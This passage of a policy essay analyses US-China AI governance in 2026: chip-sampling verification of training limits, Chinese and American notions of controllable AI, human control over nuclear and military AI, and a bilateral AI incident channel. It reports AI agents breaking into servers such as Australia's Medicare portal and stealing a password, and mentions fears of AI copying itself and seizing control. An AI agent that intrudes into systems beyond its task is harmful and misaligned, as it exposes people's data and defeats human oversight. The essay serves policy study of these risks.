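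Fear of losing a race to build the most powerful AI explains much less of the EU's decision to delay some of its AI rules. The EU kept its duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, although companies had asked it to pause those too. Those would have been the obvious rules to delay if the EU had been following Trump's argument. Europe also has no lead over China in frontier models to protect. Its companies were worried about the cost of using AI in ordinary products and services. A European benefits office that wants to use an AI agent before December 2027 can still assess the effect on claimants' rights first.

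## Whether rival governments can agree on safeguards

The European Union could postpone its rules on its own. The United States could also adopt safeguards alone, but Trump objects that China would not do the same. His objection would be much weaker if the United States and China accepted the same safeguard and each could tell whether the other was complying.

### A danger that rivals share

Suppose an American company's agent is researching drug prices and breaks into a server at China's health ministry, much as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to computers in the United States. An American spy might leave the same traces, so the investigators cannot easily tell that nobody ordered the intrusion. If China treats it as the start of a cyberattack, it may retaliate for an accident that American officials have not yet heard about.

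Neither the American nor the Chinese government would gain from a misunderstanding over AI, whichever of them leads in it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side on AI talks, said in November that a new dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Distrust is still an obstacle. If American officials called Beijing to blame an intrusion on an AI agent acting without orders, they would be giving the same explanation they would give after a deliberate attack. The call would be easier to believe if they made it before China noticed the intrusion, since an attacker would be unlikely to reveal itself. Handing over the agent's records would also help. But each government sees the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China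 cooperation* (2026), and officials who think that way will be suspicious of even a sincere warning.

### Checking a hotline and checking a limit on training

A hotline is easy to check, because either side can call it and see whether anyone answers. It also costs almost nothing, so neither side has much reason to cheat. It can still fail when it is needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the Americans at least knew immediately that he had declined.

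A limit on AI training is much harder to check than a limit on nuclear warheads. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. A trained model is harder to count because it is a file that its owner can copy in secret. Satellites can photograph a data centre and help analysts estimate how much electricity it uses, but the same chips can be used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers.

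In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI models were trained. Each specialised chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would record the data and settings used to train each model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, then repeat small parts of the declared training to confirm that it produced the saved fingerprints.

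Inspectors need to check only a small sample of a country's declared chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden model. If inspectors pick n chips at random, the chance that at least one was used for that model is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for 300 chips. But if the country keeps the chips it uses for the forbidden model in an undeclared building, inspectors would miss them even if they checked every declared chip.

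Undeclared chips are a realistic worry. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China is also trying to make its own advanced chips, which would not appear in American sales records. Inspection would also have to be mutual, so American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors near their most valuable models, which American officials already fear China will steal or copy.

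Even a limit that inspectors could check might be hard to agree on, because the same rule would affect the United States and China differently. American developers have perhaps ten times as much computing power as Chinese developers, so a high limit on the size of training runs might restrict only the Americans. If both countries froze their best models, China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. China has rejected three-way cuts in nuclear weapons on the related grounds that the United States and Russia have far more of them (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

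### How Chinese leaders describe the problem

President Xi Jinping spoke about controlling AI well before the incidents of 2026. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's most senior officials, that China must ensure AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". He repeated the phrase at a Politburo session in April 2025 and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China called on developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.

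Those words can mean different things, even though an American official might willingly sign a document containing any of them. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", including the security of the Party's rule. "Controllable" might mean that a person can stop an AI agent, or that the authorities can stop a chatbot from saying something they dislike.

Much of China's AI regulation concerns what chatbots say. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Technical guidance from 2024 tells companies to prepare a set of questions that a chatbot should refuse, and to check that it refuses at least 95% of them and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. These checks do not test whether a model is under human control. A model could pass both and still steal a nurse's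 password when working as an agent. One that discussed the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre freely would fail the Party's test even if it always stopped when its operator told it to.

The Chinese and American governments both care what models say, though Trump's order against "woke AI" covers only the models that federal agencies buy. Chinese concern about AI also extends beyond censorship. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a national standards committee warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework is guidance, not law, but an American safety researcher would recognise the danger it describes. The two countries could avoid some of the confusion over words like "safe" by agreeing on specific behaviour. For example, a rule that an agent must stop when an authorised person tells it to leaves much less room for censorship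 than a rule that AI must be safe.

In July, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the American interest in AI talks, Asia Times (2026) reported. They said the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further.

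Digital Journal's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that discussion in Beijing had turned towards national security risks by September 20, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Kevin Xu, founder of an American technology hedge fund, told Digital Journal that China and the United States had "more similarities than differences" on AI safety issues. The shift makes sense, because an agent that can break into Hugging Face might also break into a Chinese ministry. Chinese developers are also only months behind, so they may soon have similar agents.

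There is less evidence that the incidents changed China's policy. Xi spoke about human control years earlier, and he and Trump discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May, before any of the incidents became public. That summit produced new channels for consultation, though DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called their promise "uncertain". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published the same month, credited the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. The incidents probably gave the two governments something specific to discuss in talks they were already planning.

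### The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons

The best-known agreement on AI between the United States and China is a single sentence about nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government reported the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

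The sentence leaves "human control" and "the decision" undefined. An AI system could read satellite data, report incoming missiles and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide, no other source of information and a strong tendency to believe the machine could then order a launch. The system would arguably comply with the agreement because a human made the decision, even though the AI supplied every reason for it. The Pentagon's 2022 policy was stricter. It required a human to be involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which would cover the warning as well as the order.

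The agreement also has no inspections, and neither government would let the other examine its nuclear command system. It may hold anyway, because letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would mean giving up a power that leaders guard closely. Governments are tempted to automate mainly because they fear that an enemy's first strike could kill their leaders before they gave any order. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that situation. A government that became more afraid of a surprise attack might be more tempted to break the agreement.

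Neither government seems to have repeated the 2024 sentence since Trump returned to office. The closest equivalent came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported.

This agreement is broader than the 2024 one because it covers conventional forces, but it is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by watching a screen while a system picks targets. Nobody has said whether a drone strike on one vehicle or a cyberattack on a power grid would count as "major". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Earlier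 in the year, the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare, though it objected mainly to letting a supplier set the limit.

The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is Xi's proposal, not a joint commitment.

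Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration the same day. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) quotes its promises that nuclear war "must never be fought" and that the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Neither promise mentions AI. The dialogue would be a natural place to repeat the 2024 sentence and have Russia join it, but it has no date or agenda.

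### The channel for AI incidents

On September 20, four days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This omission probably made the proposal easier to accept, since the two governments could discuss incidents without first settling their largest dispute over technology.

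In its account of the summit, published on September 25, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for the technology in general and not a claim about its capability, but Xinhua was still calling it artificial intelligence two months later.

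Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement on September 26. China also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on regular contact between officials was an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

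The two texts therefore agree that the channel will exist but contain little about how to use it. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Bessent has said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

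Without a threshold for reporting, officials could report too little or too much. The Medicare agent reached only aggregate statistics and file names, so an official might decide that a similar breach in China was too small to report. Chinese investigators who found it themselves might disagree. But if officials reported every minor intrusion, the recipients might stop paying attention.

A government also can't report a breach it doesn't know about. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about four weeks before it told Australia. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could not have warned China through the channel until OpenAI told them, and the September accord with developers has no penalties for failing to report a breach. An American law requiring companies to report such breaches within a day or two would make the channel more useful, and it would not need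 China's agreement.

The two countries could agree on the channel within a week because it does not commit either of them to test models, limit training or let anyone inspect a data centre. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. A channel that officials used every month for small matters would help more than one they had never tried, because the people on each side would know one another and have some idea of when to believe each other.

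### Whether Trump's two positions are compatible

On September 26, the day China confirmed the channel, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" on AI. Asked about working with China, he said he would "rather not integrate" because America was far ahead. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies.

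Taken literally, Trump's remarks are compatible with the channel. His words about "integrating" and "opening up" suggest that he was thinking of shared technology, which the channel does not require. The two governments can warn each other of a danger without sharing designs or agreeing to work more slowly, so using the channel would not give up any of the American lead.

His position is harder to reconcile with what Bessent said in November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Agreeing on how to test models is a modest form of governing AI together. It could also reveal something about what each side's models can do, since a country that explains how it tests for a dangerous ability shows that it thinks the ability is possible.

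A good defence of the administration would be that safety tests are worth sharing even with a rival, because an accident with a Chinese model could harm Americans, but Trump has not made this argument. In Shenzhen he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported. The same day he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

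The two positions are compatible as long as the governments only talk and exchange warnings, but they would conflict if the talks produced a proposal that delayed an American model by even a month. Chinese officials have to guess which position would prevail, and they have little reason to offer a safeguard that limits their developers while Trump says he will not accept one. Trump can say the same of China, which has not offered to limit its developers either.

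The dialogue could still be useful below that level. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Governments need that definition to write or check a limit on frontier models, although it restricts nobody by itself.

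### Carney's warning and Britain's plan for the G20

Other governments have a stake in any agreement because American and Chinese models run in their hospitals and offices. On November 18, as Asian and Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk". He cited risks to the economy, biological security, democracy and human dignity (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

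Those risks would require different agreements. To address biological weapons, the United States and China could both require developers to test whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, and neither would have to change its political system. An agreement to protect democracy would be much harder for China to accept, because a one-party state will not accept Canada's idea of what threatens democracy. Creating any global body with power over companies would also require Trump to drop his opposition to global rules, and China to give up the veto it would have under the consensus-based framework it prefers.

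Carney said in June that Canada lacked the leverage to push back against foreign AI suppliers. He can argue for global rules, but he cannot offer either power much in return for accepting them. A coalition of democracies that bought AI together might have more influence over companies than over governments, for example by refusing to buy models that lack independent testing.

Britain has a better opportunity, because it will chair the G20 in 2027 and the United States and China are both members. Burnham wants the group to adopt the Manchester Compact, whose four guardrails cover human control, openness about incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 normally works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Trump or Xi could block the text, or accept it and then do nothing.

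The United States and China have agreed on general principles before. Both endorsed the G20's first AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023. But in February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement at an AI summit in Paris that China signed. The United States then boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. Burnham could also pursue an agreement without the United States in 2027, but a compact on frontier AI would achieve much less without the country that builds the strongest models.

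The practical demands on the two powers would depend on how Britain turned its principles into duties. The table lists plausible duties for human control, openness about incidents and independent checks. For comparison, it also includes a limit on training.

| Commitment | What Washington would have to do | What Beijing would have to do | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can stop an AI system | Require a working way to stop agents | The same, separately from its rules on speech | Test models on sale; internal ones stay hidden |
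| Prompt incident reports | Replace voluntary disclosure with a legal duty | Let companies tell foreigners about accidents | Victims can compare dates |
| Independent checks on developers | Make the accord's audits stricter and compulsory | Accept experts whom the Party does not direct | Publish the methods and results |
| A limit on training | Restrict the leading companies | Restrict companies that are trying to catch up | Inspect chips and data centres |

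The independent checks would probably be hardest for Beijing to accept. American companies have already promised to hire outside auditors, though on weak terms, whereas an expert in China who contradicted the authorities might be at personal risk. Foreign experts would avoid that problem but raise fears of spying in both countries. Britain has offered AISI's expertise to other governments, but Beijing may not regard a close American ally as neutral. It might more readily accept evaluators from several countries, as in Ramaphosa's proposal to BRICS.

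A government can check some of a rival's AI models without permission. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so CAISI could test DeepSeek's on its own machines. The strongest American models are closed, so China can examine them only through whatever access it can get. Neither government can see the models that the other country's companies keep for internal use, and OpenAI's incidents showed that such models can cause trouble before they go on sale.

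Prompt incident reporting looks like the most promising duty for Britain to pursue. It would not slow developers' research, so Trump's argument about the lead hardly applies, and it fits Xi's call for more communication. But China would have to relax its 2021 rules, which forbid technology companies from telling foreigners about security flaws without state permission. Each side could partly check the other's compliance without inspecting data centres. A government that found a foreign agent in its systems could compare the date of the break-in with the date of the warning to see whether the other side had kept its promise.
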